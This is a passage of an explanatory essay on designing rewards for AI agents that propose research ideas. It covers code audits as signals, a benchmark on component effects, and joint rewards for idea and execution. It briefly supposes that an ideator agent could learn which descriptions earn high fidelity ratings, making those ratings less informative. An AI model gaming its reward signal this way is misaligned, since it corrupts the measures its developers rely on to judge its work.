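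A signal such as a code audit belongs in an ideator's reward if it changes the estimate of the idea's quality once the score is known. Suppose half of all ideas are good, the executor implements an idea faithfully 60% of the time, and only a good idea in faithful code shows a gain. After a result with no gain, the chance that the idea is good is 0.2/0.7, or 29%. A perfect audit would change this to 0% if the code is faithful and 50% if it isn't. An audit that catches only half of the unfaithful programs, with no false alarms, would change it to 20% if it finds no problem and 50% if it does. Even this weaker audit belongs in the reward, though a clean report from it should count for less.

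If the same executor carries out every idea on one task, its baseline score is constant and doesn't help identify the better idea. The baseline score becomes informative when executors or tasks vary. Si and colleagues had little reason to include the length of the ideator's reasoning in their reward, since nothing suggested that longer reasoning meant a better idea at a given score.

The principle has limits here. In Holmström's model, extra signals help partly because they protect a cautious worker from bad luck. An ideator has no income to protect, so the benefit is a less noisy or less biased reward. The proof also assumes that the employer knows how signals depend on actions. Holmström and Paul Milgrom later showed that paying for the parts of a job that are easy to measure can draw effort away from the rest. A fidelity rating may become much less informative once an ideator learns which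 descriptions earn high ratings.

### Finding the component that caused a gain

An idea often contains several changes, and perhaps only one of them helps. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticised papers for presenting several changes together without testing which were necessary. The usual test is an ablation, in which researchers remove one of the changes and see how much performance drops. This measures that change's effect only in combination with all the others.

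*WhatWorkedBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can work out the effects of components in every combination. The benchmark has 36 tasks of eight kinds, including classification, image restoration and text search. Each task has four or six components that can be on or off, and the team ran all 16 or 64 combinations. An agent sees the code and the scores with everything off and everything on. It then chooses a limited number of further measurements and predicts the score of every combination. The first author also led the audit of repeated implementations.

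One text-search task has one option to ignore how often a word appears in a document and another to reduce the weight of repeated words. The table shows the quality of the search results (higher is better).

| | Count every repetition | Ignore repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Normal weight | 0.384 | 0.544 |
| Reduced weight | 0.629 | 0.544 |

Ignoring repetitions adds 0.160 with normal weights and subtracts about 0.084 with reduced weights. Shapley's rule would credit it with about +0.04, although the best combination leaves it out. In 24 of the 36 tasks, at least one component reversed in this way, with positive and negative effects each larger than 5% of the task's range of scores.

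A system can also find the best combination of components without estimating their effects accurately. With eight measurements, a simple statistical model picked the best combination on 15 of 22 four-component datasets. In 13 of those 15, its estimate of at least one effect was off by more than 10% of the range. A reward based on the final score would have counted all 15 as complete successes. Ning and colleagues also tested two DeepSeek models on 12 datasets. On an accuracy scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming that no component has any effect, Flash scored 0.82 and Pro, which failed to submit one of its answers, scored 0.69.

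These tasks could supply an unusually clean reward for one part of research judgment. The correct effects are known, and the agent earns credit for predicting them, so it gains nothing by favouring components that are easy to program. But the components are switches in small, finished programs with fixed seeds, so the benchmark leaves out bugs, tuning and differences between executors. It also can't test whether an agent would think of a useful component.

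### The case for rewarding idea and execution together

A laboratory that wants a faster training program and will keep the one it tests has little reason to divide the credit between the idea and the code. A program that scores 60 is equally useful whichever is responsible, so the raw score measures what the laboratory wants. Dividing the credit requires extra runs and debatable choices about defaults, fidelity and equal tuning, and each of these gives an ideator something new to exploit.

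Good judgment also includes knowing what can be built. A researcher with two months and eight processors shows poor taste by choosing a project that needs a thousand processors. Senior researchers learn which ideas their colleagues can carry out and choose among those. On this view, best-case quality may be of little use if nobody achieves it, so executor-relative quality is the right target, and an idea whose implementations repeatedly crash deserves a score of zero.

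Training the two roles together might also remove the executor's weaknesses instead of teaching the ideator to avoid them. FloWright, by Guo and colleagues, provides some evidence for this. Training one role raised average accuracy by 2.83 points, while training several agents together raised it by 5.03. But the version closest to an ideator and its executor, which trained the planning agent along with the agents that carry out the work, gained only 3.06 points, barely more than training one role. The tasks involved documents, code and mathematics problems, not research.

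The case for a joint reward is strongest when the executor used in training will also do the later work. In the invented example, an ideator trained with the weak executor learns to reject the new idea. After an upgrade to the strong executor, that choice loses 5 points. Coding agents have improved quickly enough during 2026 to make this a practical concern.

Si and colleagues' reward also falls short under the joint view. If only the working program matters, the laboratory needs one excellent result, but training improved the average result without improving the best. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which reports the same training run, makes this argument. A reward for beating the best result so far would fit the goal better, but most ideas would then receive no reward, and ideas with erratic results would have an advantage.

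A laboratory could keep feasibility in the reward without teaching the ideator a fixed preference for easy ideas. It could train the ideator with several executors and tell it each time which one will do the work and how much compute is available. The ideator could then learn to propose the old idea to the weak executor and the new idea to the strong one. It would still need some experience with each new executor, but it wouldn't have to unlearn a general bias against difficult ideas.
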